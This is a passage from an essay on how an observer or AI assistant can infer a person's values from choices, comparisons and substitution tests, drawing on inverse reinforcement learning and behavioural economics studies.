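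The first experiments pair up the states and let the agent either stay in its current state or move to the other one in the pair. One environment can contain all the pairs, so each experiment halves the number of candidates for the best state. A similar series finds the worst state. The remaining experiments let the agent choose, in each of the other states, between staying and taking a gamble that leads to either the best state or the worst. If Alice is indifferent between vegetables and a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the best state, vegetables are worth 0.7 on a scale where the worst state is 0 and the best is 1. Each of these experiments halves the range of possible values for all the states at once. With 1,000 states and a permitted error of 0.01, the method takes about 27 experiments, with 10 to find the best state, 10 to find the worst and 7 to value the rest.

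The answer leaves the units and the zero point open, but is otherwise as complete as behavior allows. The weak point is the assumption that the observer can build any environment, which Amin and Singh themselves call unrealistic. They also simulated a more limited observer who could only add and remove walls in a 10-by-10 maze. The best square was worth 10, five others were worth 1, and the rest nothing. Even the best of 1,300 attempts to infer these rewards from a single maze had an average worst error of more than 5. Choosing each new maze to rule out as many of the remaining reward functions as possible worked well.

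Real people don't always take the best action, and Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, make use of this. They assume that a person usually picks better actions but sometimes picks worse ones, and that the observer knows how random her choices are. How often she picks an action then shows how much better it is than the others. Even so, a single environment is not enough. For *any* function v that assigns numbers to states, the reward function

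r(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ × (expected v of the next state)

explains her behavior perfectly and makes v her value function. Here π(a|s) is how often she takes action a in state s, and λ measures how random her choices are.

Counting the unknowns shows why. The lunch example has four states (the start, M, S and E). If each offers two actions, the observer has eight rewards to find. The frequencies of the two actions in each state add up to 1, so behavior supplies only four independent numbers. The four remaining unknowns, one for each state, correspond to v. Behavior in one environment therefore gives no direct information about how much of an action's appeal is immediate and how much comes from what it leads to. Cao and colleagues point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods resolve this ambiguity by tacitly assuming that the person never looks ahead.

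An observer can provably recover a person's reward function, up to a constant, from their behavior in two environments. This requires that the same reward function guide behavior in both and that the environments differ in the right way. The environments can differ in where actions lead or in how heavily the person discounts the future.

Substitution tests also compare two environments, but a single new offer changes too little to meet Cao's condition. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned that condition into one that is easy to check. The observer writes down an equation for each action in each state, requiring both environments to imply the same reward. With n states, the observer can recover the rewards up to a constant if and only if 2n − 1 of these equations are independent. The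 lunch example has four states and eight equations, so seven must be independent. But Alice has a real choice only at the start. At M, S and E, both actions lead to the same place, so three of the equations have the same left-hand side as another, and at most five can be independent. To get more independent equations, the observer would have to give Alice real choices in other states too, not just offer her a capsule.

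Rolland and colleagues extend the condition to three or more environments. They also prove that no number of environments is enough if the state includes something, such as the weather, that changes independently of everything else, including the person's actions. Alice may be much happier on sunny days, but she can't cause them, so adding 5 to the reward for every sunny day wouldn't change anything she does. This ambiguity is harmless as long as the assistant can't affect her weather either. But if the assistant could choose where she lived, it might be unable to tell from her past behavior how much she valued sunshine.

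An observer who only needs to predict choices in certain new environments needs less information. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features and that the learner can choose from a fixed set of environments. The learner first watches an expert once in each environment, then returns to whichever one is expected to give the most new information. In simulations, this method learned an equally transferable reward with up to five times fewer demonstrations than other methods. Villin and colleagues also prove that the worst loss across the available environments shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of rounds, at a rate that does not depend on the number of environments.

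| Result | Main assumptions | What the observer can recover |
|---|---|---|
| Amin and Singh | Optimal behavior, rewards that depend only on the state, freedom to build any environment | Rewards up to units and zero point, after few experiments |
| Cao and colleagues | Two sufficiently different environments, choices that are random in a known way | Rewards up to a constant |
| Rolland and colleagues | Same kind of choices, two or more environments | Rewards up to a constant, if enough equations are independent |
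| Villin and colleagues | Known features, choices that are random in a known way, a fixed set of environments | A reward function that works across the set |

### Separating goals from forecasts

An observer can also ask Alice to compare short clips instead of watching what she does. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) proves that unlimited comparisons between clips of every length would determine the reward of every possible move, without a change of environment. This works because people make mistakes. If Alice picks one clip over a second 90 percent of the time, but over a third only 60 percent of the time, the observer learns how strong each preference is. Someone who never made a mistake would reveal only the order of her preferences. The proof assumes that Alice judges each clip only by the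 reward inside it, and that her mistakes follow a particular formula.

People seem to look past the end of a clip, which is why Marklund and Van Roy add a forecast to its reward. They call the total the bootstrapped return:

score = total reward in the clip + V(final state)

V is the person's own forecast, which may be wrong. After learning both parts, the system acts on the rewards alone.

Suppose, as before, that Alice is certain that vegetables will keep her healthy but gives the capsule an 80 percent chance. She likes both foods equally, so we can set their own rewards to 0, and we can leave out anything that happens after she becomes healthy. She would score four clips like this:

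| Clip | Reward in the clip | Her forecast at the end | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eats vegetables | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Takes the capsule | 0 | 8 | 8 |
| Eats vegetables, then is healthy | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Takes the capsule, then is healthy | 10 | 0 | 10 |

She prefers the first clip to the second but is indifferent between the third and the fourth. A system that assumed she counted only reward couldn't explain both answers, because vegetables would have to be worth 2 more than the capsule in the first comparison and the same as the capsule in the second. A system with a forecast term can explain both by attributing her reluctance to doubt about the capsule instead of love of vegetables.

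Comparing the third and fourth clips is a substitution test that doesn't depend on her forecasts, which cancel because both clips end in the same state. Only the rewards of the two foods can make a difference. The comparison still can't show whether she likes vegetables or dislikes the capsule.

Marklund and Van Roy base their model on two axioms. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences among complete futures, including uncertain ones. The second is that she prefers one clip to another exactly when she prefers the future she imagines after it. The rules by which she imagines the future unfolding can be wrong, but they must be the same after every clip. From these axioms, they prove that some pair of reward function and forecast fits all her preferences between clips. They also prove that the reward function in every such pair represents her preferences among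 complete futures.

The second axiom is more demanding than it looks. If watching the capsule work makes Alice trust it more, her forecasts will change between questions. The axiom also requires her to believe that where a clip ends makes no difference to how often each state occurs in the very long run. That may be reasonable for a robot that can always walk back across a grid, but not for a ring that someone melts down. (Marklund and Van Roy can cover some preferences that break the axiom by adding imaginary states.)

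One test of the method used two simulated people who wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 5-by-5 grid and stay there. One understood the grid, while the other believed that it wrapped around and so valued the other corners highly. The two made different choices, but the method recovered the same reward function from both. When the short clips being compared always ended in different states, it needed about 15,000 comparisons, or 600 per square, to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is far more than a person would answer about an everyday choice such as lunch. Comparing clips that ended in the same state made learning faster, especially when the forecasts were large.

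### Choosing informative scenarios

Well-chosen scenarios can greatly reduce the number of questions needed. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Environment Design for Active Preference Learning* (Tung, Hayes and Roncone, 2025) introduced CRED, a method for robots that learn from comparisons between routes. CRED keeps a range of estimates of how much a person cares about each feature, such as distance or grass. It takes estimates that differ widely, finds the best route under each, and selects the pair of routes whose comparison should reduce its uncertainty most. It also changes the imagined environment, perhaps by turning grass into gravel, to find one where the estimates lead to more clearly different routes.

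With ten simulated users, CRED converged within 15 comparisons, while the next best method took about 25 and didn't always converge. Tung and his co-authors then used the learned rewards to plan routes in new environments. These routes fell short of the best possible by an average of 0.70 percent on a grid and 0.01 percent on a street map, which was 84 and 97 percent less than with the best competing method. Without changes to the environment, CRED fell short by 4.54 and 1.72 percent. But changing the environment didn't help much on its own. When the system planned from its average guess instead of comparing very different ones, the shortfalls were 4.77 and 3.49 percent.

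*CRED* (Tung, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested a later version on three simulated tasks. The correlations between the learned and true rewards were 0.998 for landing a spacecraft, 0.979 for carrying coffee across a cluttered table and 0.906 for delivering food. The researchers also asked 25 people to answer six comparisons for each of the last two tasks. The median correlation was 0.97 for the coffee task and 0.78 for the delivery task. The better of two competing methods reached 0.75 and 0.57, although its difference from CRED on the coffee task was not statistically significant.

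Six comparisons is much more practical than 15,000, but CRED had an easier problem because it assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of a few features the designers have already listed. The experimenters also told participants what to prefer, so that they could check the answers. The study therefore shows that people can convey an assigned preference in six comparisons, but it did not test whether six are enough to identify a person's own preferences.

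The coffee task also shows what these scenarios may leave untested. Participants were told to prefer that the robot not carry the cup over electronics, and CRED learned this preference as a reward. But people presumably want to keep coffee away from a laptop only because it might spill. CRED moved the objects around the table, but carrying coffee over a laptop was a bad idea in every arrangement. If somebody put a lid on the cup, the robot might keep taking a needlessly long route. A scenario can test whether avoiding the laptop is a means or an end only if it breaks the link between the possible means and the end it serves, as the injection did for Alice's vegetables.

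### When the assumptions fail

All these methods assume that the rewards stay fixed when the environment changes, but a new option can change what a person wants. Alice might not care about her home-grown vegetables until everyone around her is living on capsules, and then start to treasure them. Her refusal of the capsule would correctly show what she values now, but an observer who combined it with her earlier choices would be averaging two different sets of values.

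Status quo bias causes a similar problem. If Alice would turn down a small bonus to switch from either food to the other, no fixed values of m and s can explain both refusals. The theorem by Cao and colleagues allows for this, since it states that the reward function either doesn't exist or is unique up to a constant. A system that looks for the best fit may return one anyway. The observer could solve this by including what Alice already has in the state, but her tendency to keep it would then appear as a reward, whether or not it was a bias.

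The model of how people choose also has to be right. Villin and colleagues show that their method tolerates some error in this model, with an extra loss proportional to how far the expert's behavior is from optimal. The bootstrapped return tolerates more error than its rivals because it also works for people who ignore the future, whose forecasts are zero. But it can fail for people who judge a clip by how close each action comes to the best one available and are wrong about where actions lead. Loss aversion doesn't fit any of these models neatly, since the same ring is worth more to Alice when she is giving it up than when she is getting it.

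A reward function can also distinguish only between things that the state description distinguishes. Suppose an assistant describes rings only by their metal, size and design. Alice's grandmother's ring and a perfect copy are then the same state and must have the same reward. If Alice refuses to swap the ring for the copy plus $20, the assistant can only conclude that she made a mistake or doesn't want the money. Observing her in more environments won't help, because no reward function over those states can value the original above the copy.

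Adding the ring's history to the description fixes this, but someone has to know that the history might matter. The number of combinations to consider also grows quickly. If a house contains 20 objects and each could be an original or a copy, there are 2²⁰, or about a million. Assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of features, with one weight for each object's history, makes this manageable. But it also implies that Alice would mind losing one of her grandmother's two rings just as much whether or not she still had the other.

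Some of the most useful environments would be impossible to build even with a perfect description. Amin and Singh's experimenter can put an agent in any state by any route, but a tester can't offer Alice a second ring from her grandmother's wedding if there was only one.

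## How an AI system could run the test on real people

Many of the things an AI assistant might offer to replace are easier to test than a ring from one particular wedding. Suppose Alice heats her house with a wood stove that her father installed, and her assistant finds a heat pump that would keep the house just as warm for the same money. Before recommending it, the assistant could find out what she values about the stove in five steps:

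1. List the ends that the stove may serve, such as heating the house, heating it during a power cut, giving her flames to watch, and bringing over the neighbor who delivers the logs.
2. Put together substitutes that each serve all of these ends but one.
3. Check that she believes the substitutes work.
4. Ask in both directions: what she would want for giving up the stove and, once she has the heat pump, what she would pay to have the stove back.
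5. Vary the stove's history separately from its function, by offering her another stove of the same model that her father never touched.

### Finding the ends and the prices

Any end missing from the list will later look like final value, so the assistant should take most care over the list. Language models can help by interviewing people at length. For *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024), Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman had a chatbot interview a representative sample of 500 Americans about three divisive requests to an AI system, including one for advice about abortion. They follow the philosopher Charles Taylor in defining values as criteria for choosing that are "not merely instrumental". Someone looking for a restaurant where she can reconnect with a dear friend wants it to be open and to allow some intimacy, but only the intimacy counts as a value on Taylor's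 definition. About 89 percent of participants felt that the process represented them well.

But the interview depends on what people say matters to them. The woman choosing a restaurant may want intimacy only because it will revive the friendship, which would make it a means. A chatbot could ask whether she would still want a quiet table if a noisy one would help the friendship just as much.

People can also use the same word for different ends. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) analyzed written answers from 1,500 people in 75 countries and found that 49 percent asked for truthfulness. But some of them meant claims with sources, some meant expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. If Alice calls the stove "cozy", she could mean the heat, the flames or the smell of the smoke, and each would call for a different substitute.

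A heat pump with a backup battery, plus a weekly invitation to the neighbor, would give Alice everything on the list except the flames. If she turns it down, she wants the flames either for their own sake or for something still missing from the list. Leaving out one end at a time is quick, but it can mislead when either of two ends can make up for losing the other. If the flames and the neighbor's visits both cheer her up in winter, she may hardly mind losing one of them but mind losing both a lot. To find this out, the assistant would have to test combinations of ends, and six ends have 64 combinations.

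The assistant also needs people to state their true prices. Economists often achieve this with a random offer. Alice names the smallest sum she would take for the stove, and then a computer draws an offer. If the offer is at least as high as her figure, she gets the full offer and gives up the stove. Otherwise, she keeps it. Her figure determines whether she sells but not how much she gets, so she gains nothing by exaggerating. If she would accept $550 but says $700, and the computer draws $600, she misses a sale she would have been glad to make.

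### Working out the parts

Alice's answers might look like this, with invented numbers in units of $10. Heat and the other results of having the stove are worth 100 to her. She thinks the heat pump has a 90 percent chance of providing them all, so she values it at 90. She places a final value of 20 on having a wood fire. Her attachment to this particular stove is worth another 15, and she values whatever she currently has by an extra 10.

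| Question | What she compares | Her answer |
|---|---|---|
| What would she want for giving up her stove? | (100 + 20 + 15 + 10) − 90 | 55 |
| With the heat pump installed, what would she pay for her own stove? | (100 + 20 + 15) − (90 + 10) | 35 |
| With the heat pump installed, what would she pay for another stove like it? | (100 + 20) − (90 + 10) | 20 |

The assistant sees only the three answers and her stated confidence in the heat pump, but it can work backward from them:

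pull = (55 − 35) / 2 = 10

attachment = 35 − 20 = 15

final value = 20 + 10 − 10 = 20

The pull raises her first answer by 10 and lowers her second by 10, so it is half the difference. The two stoves in the last two questions differ only in their history, so the difference between those answers is her attachment. To get the final value, the assistant starts with the 20 she would pay for another stove, adds back the pull that now favors the heat pump, and subtracts the 10 that comes from her doubt. If it had asked only the first question, it might have put all 55 down to a love of wood fires. (The attachment may be final value too, if she values this stove for its own sake because her father installed it. Or she may want it only as a reminder of him, and these three questions can't tell which.)

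Alice should live with the heat pump for a while before answering the last two questions, and by then she may trust it more. Suppose a cold winter convinces her completely. She would now pay only 25 for her own stove and 10 for another one. If the assistant kept using her old doubt, it would put both the pull and the final value at 15. It has to ask how sure she is each time and subtract her doubt at that time from each answer before comparing them. That leaves 45 and 25, and half the difference is 10 again.

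Even so, the parts may not simply add up. Alice might treasure her father's stove only as long as it heats the house, as he meant it to. In that case, she wouldn't still value it at 15 out of attachment once it no longer lit. Her budget matters too, because it limits what she can pay but not what she can demand. If she misses her own stove as much as ever but offers only 25 for it because she is short of cash, the assistant will overestimate the pull.

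Cohen and Nebel would deny that Alice's pull toward what she already has must be an error, and it may not even be a preference for what she has. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that people sometimes neither prefer one of two options nor find them equally good, such as when they choose between a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and a secure one without political freedom. If a stove and a heat pump are like this for Alice, then 55 and 35 are the two ends of a range. The heat pump is clearly better with more than 55 on top, and the stove is clearly better if the amount is less than 35. In between, she can't say which is better, so she stays with what she has. In that case there is no pull to remove, and the midpoint is not her true price.

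Where people do favor what they own, ownership may not be the only cause. *What Makes Buyers Willing to Pay More?* (Raeva-Beri and Jansson-Boyd, 2025) points out that researchers studying this effect usually hand sellers the item and tell them it is theirs, but do neither for buyers. Some of the difference may therefore come from touch. The assistant could reduce this problem by letting Alice use both kinds of heating before asking her anything.

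### What people pay to decide for themselves

An assistant that makes good choices for someone offers her a substitute for making them herself. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) developed a way to measure what people would give up to keep the right to decide, separating the value of the right itself from that of its payoffs. A large majority of participants valued the right beyond what it earned them.

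In the first half of the experiment, each participant is either a principal, who starts with the right to decide, or an agent, who might decide for her. Whoever decides picks one of two projects and pays for an effort level from 0 to 100, which is the project's percentage chance of success. The principal also sets a minimum effort level, and she hands over the decision only if the agent has chosen at least that much.

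In one of the ten games, success pays the principal 180 points if she picked her favorite project and 140 if the agent picked his. Failure pays her 100. An effort of e costs whoever decides e²/100 points. Her average earnings are then

if she decides: 100 + 0.8e − e²/100, which is highest at e = 40, where she earns 116

if the agent decides: 100 + 0.4e, which is also 116 at e = 40

So a principal who cares only about her average earnings should set the minimum at 40. If she sets it at 60, she is demanding an average of 124 and turns down offers that would earn her almost 8 points more than deciding for herself.

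A high minimum might also come from the principal's attitude to risk. In the second half, each principal prices two lotteries for every game. One has the payoffs and odds of her own decision, and the other has those of delegating at exactly her minimum. Neither lottery involves a right to decide. Each also pays another participant what the agent would have received, so concern for the agent can't explain a difference in price. If she cared only about the payoffs, she would price the lotteries equally, because she chose the minimum at which keeping and delegating were equally good to her. If she prices the delegation lottery higher, the difference is how much she was willing to lose to make the decision herself.

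On average, principals priced the delegation lottery 16.7 percent higher. In a paper with the same main title as the original, *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Buffat, Praxmarer and Sutter (2020) repeated the experiment with 60 new principals and got 17.0 percent. In the game above, a risk-neutral principal would have to demand a minimum effort of about 89 to show a premium that large.

This is a well-built substitution test because the lotteries match the payoffs exactly and nobody has to trust that they work. However, principals begin with the right to decide, so the 17 percent may include some pull of the present option. Korting (2019), in *Taking a Load Off*, looked for such an effect. Students searched a grid for hidden words at $1 a word, with 30 seconds to do it, and could buy another 30 seconds. Korting then asked what flat fee for the extra time they would prefer to a lottery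 that might take away the chance to buy it. For example, suppose that the extra time is worth $3 to a student, and that the lottery lets her buy it for $1.25 with a probability of 80 percent. If she is neutral about risk and doesn't care about control, her fee should be

0.8 × 1.25 + 0.2 × 3 = $1.60

On average, students named fees 9 to 32 percent higher than their predicted amounts, although no other person would have taken over the decision. Korting offered to swap one lottery for another with a higher or lower risk of losing control. The results showed little sign that losing control mattered more than regaining it, beyond the reluctance people show when they trade ordinary lotteries. This makes it less likely that a preference for the option people already have explains most of the premium.

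The premium grew almost in proportion to the amount at stake and to the probability of losing control, so it was more like a percentage than a fixed sum. This is evidence against simple addition. If Alice's love of wood fires worked the same way, it would be worth a fifth as much to her as the heat, and she would appear to love fires less in a mild winter.

Korting wanted to know why so few households let electricity companies switch off their air conditioners at busy times in return for payment. Across 32 such programs, average participation was 9.4 percent. In surveys and focus groups, people often say both that they dislike being controlled and that they distrust energy companies, so either could explain a refusal. Students still paid for control in the word search, which involved no energy company.

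People might value deciding because they want to be independent of others, enjoy power over others, or like relying on themselves. Ferreira, Hanaki and Tarroux (2020), in *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, report experiments in France and Japan that separated these motives, partly by having a computer program play the agent, since a program has no will for participants to escape or dominate. Self-reliance was the only significant motive in both countries. If that holds outside the laboratory, people may be about as reluctant to hand a decision to an AI assistant as to another person.

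The size of the premium also depends on the circumstances. Buffat and colleagues had 30 pairs act as principals together. The 21 pairs who got on well had a premium of 8.6 percent. In the other nine, at least one partner felt excluded or gave up at some point, and the premium was 38.7 percent. Nine pairs are too few for a precise figure, and the experiment doesn't show that the friction caused the difference. Still, an assistant should probably avoid asking a couple to value a possession while they are arguing.

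### Guessing instead of asking

An assistant that never makes such offers has to guess from past choices. *Deep Value Benchmark* (Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested how language models guess. In its example, a patient always picks doctors who take time to explain her options, and by coincidence all of them practice family medicine. From her choices, an assistant could conclude either that she wants thorough explanations or that she wants family doctors.

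The benchmark creates many such coincidences on purpose. A model reads 5, 20 or 40 choices in which a user always picks, say, an AI agent that avoids harm and uses formal language over one that is fair and uses informal language. Then the researchers swap the styles. The model must predict whether the user will choose the informal agent that avoids harm or the formal one that is fair.

Nine models followed the underlying value only 30 percent of the time, when guessing at random would give 50 percent. Telling them outright to follow the value raised this to 33 percent, while asking them to reason step by step lowered it to 25 percent, perhaps because their reasoning often mentioned the surface features. Showing them more of the user's choices made almost no difference. (The models, which include GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3, are now several generations old, so these rates say little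 about current systems.)

A model with a low score may still have been right about the user, because the style predicted her earlier choices exactly as well as the value did. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that a prediction based on the value isn't always the reasonable one. But the models did little better when the instructions removed the ambiguity. They did much better when the researchers told them which values the options embodied, so their main difficulty seems to be inferring the value behind a series of choices.

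The benchmark also separates deep values from shallow preferences, which is different from separating final values from instrumental ones. Its deep values are moral duties and social values, such as tradition, that people want to have on reflection, while its shallow preferences include matters of style. But someone can enjoy formal language for its own sake and want tradition only because it keeps her family together, so a model could get a perfect score and still confuse instrumental values with final ones.

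The models had to answer without asking anything. In ordinary use, an assistant could offer the patient herself the swapped choice between a thorough specialist and a hurried family doctor. Her answer would be better evidence than another 40 choices with the same coincidence. Standard training on human comparisons rarely collects this kind of evidence. As Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale point out, it records which response a person preferred but not why, and it treats a deep moral commitment like a passing taste.

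### When asking changes the answer

Participants in the study by Klingefjord and colleagues said they came away with a better idea of what was important to them. This suggests that the interview formed some of the answers it recorded. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would expect this, because they think people construct preferences from their values and reasons. On their model, a person evaluates her options in several ways, weighs the results against each other as far as she can, and then decides. Alice may judge the stove by its warmth, its beauty and her loyalty to her father. If she had never weighed these against money before, her price of 55 may not have existed until the assistant asked for it.

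The price is still useful, because she would also have to weigh these things in a real choice. But the assistant should check that her answer lasts. Korting asked students what the extra time was worth to them before and after the questions about control, to see whether those questions had changed their answers. An assistant could ask Alice its questions again a month later, in a different order. It should also record her reasons, because they apply to choices that the price doesn't cover. If loyalty to her father is why she wants the stove, she may feel the same about his workbench.

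People may also answer differently when nothing is at stake. Bartling and colleagues dealt with this by carrying out some of the participants' decisions at random, so that any answer might count, and Korting did the same. But real money doesn't guarantee careful answers. Korting kept 180 people and dropped 137 who had rushed, failed attention checks, answered inconsistently or put no value on the extra time. An assistant can't drop Alice if she is confused, as a researcher could drop a participant. If it promises to carry out one of her answers at random, she could lose the stove over a question she misread.

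A more basic objection is that people may have no fixed list of ends to find. Some people who think about AI alignment compare human values to genes. Evolution hardly ever changes plants' genes for chlorophyll, because they came early, later genes adapted to them, and replacing them now would break too much. An observer who assumed that evolution is "for" those genes and that all the others serve them could predict a good deal, but would be mistaken. On this view, people likewise start with a few early values and adopt strategies for pursuing them. Those strategies become values themselves and lead to further strategies, so no sharp line separates means from ends.

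If that is right, Alice might refuse to give up her stove because she has arranged her winters around it, not because she came to value it as an end. But the comparison doesn't fit everything people want. Many people work at a job for decades without coming to love it, and some love chocolate from the first bite. The comparison also leaves out beliefs. People who stop believing that a means works give it up but keep the end, as with the penicillin for the sister's pneumonia.

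The procedure would still be useful if the objection were correct, because it measures how easily a person could replace one thing with another and how much she would want in return. Those are facts about her whether or not she has ultimate ends. The assistant would have to stop calling the 20 in Alice's case a "final value", but the test would still show that a heat pump and $100 wouldn't make up for the loss of her stove. The assistant would also have reason to treat its results as temporary, since next year's strategies could become values too.

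### Trying a substitute before removing the original

All of these problems are less serious if Alice can change her mind. The assistant could begin by installing the heat pump and leaving the stove where it is. If she goes on lighting fires in a house that is already warm, she wants them for something besides the heat. If she doesn't, the assistant could suggest moving the stove to the barn for a winter and promise to bring it back whenever she asks. It would ask about selling the stove only after that.

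Invented numbers show when the delay is worthwhile. Suppose the assistant has asked Alice nothing yet. Scrapping the stove would bring in money and free up space worth 30 in all. The assistant thinks there is an 80 percent chance that she won't miss it, and a 20 percent chance that losing it would cost her 100. Storing it for a winter costs 5 and would reveal which is true. Then

scrap it now: 30 − 0.2 × 100 = 10

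store it first: 0.8 × 30 − 5 = 19

Scrapping the stove looks worthwhile, but storing it first is nearly twice as good, because she can have it back if she misses it. Scrapping it at once would be better only if storage cost more than 14. For a light bulb or a phone charger, a trial is almost never worth the trouble, so the full procedure is best kept for things that are hard to replace. Asking four questions about each of 300 household objects would make 1,200 questions, and Alice would presumably switch the assistant off long before answering them all.

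Trials matter even more when one system advises many people, because a single mistake can affect many households rather than one. If an assistant in a million homes wrongly assumes that stoves are only for heat, thousands of families could scrap their stoves before anyone complains.

A trial can mislead too. Alice knows that her stove is safe in the barn, so a contented winter shows only that she can do without using it. The assistant has to ask separately whether she would let someone destroy it. Her attachment may also fade during the trial, so if she doesn't miss the stove after three years, she may have stopped valuing it or may never have valued it much. Asking her several times during the first winter would help to tell these apart, because an attachment that later fades should still show early on.

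Some things can't be set aside for a trial and then restored intact. Alice can't pause her old dog's life for a winter while she tries a younger one, and a family that skips its yearly reunion as an experiment has broken the tradition. In such cases, the assistant has to rely on Alice's answers alone, even though they are flawed. It should leave the original alone unless she asks for the change herself and still wants it some weeks later.
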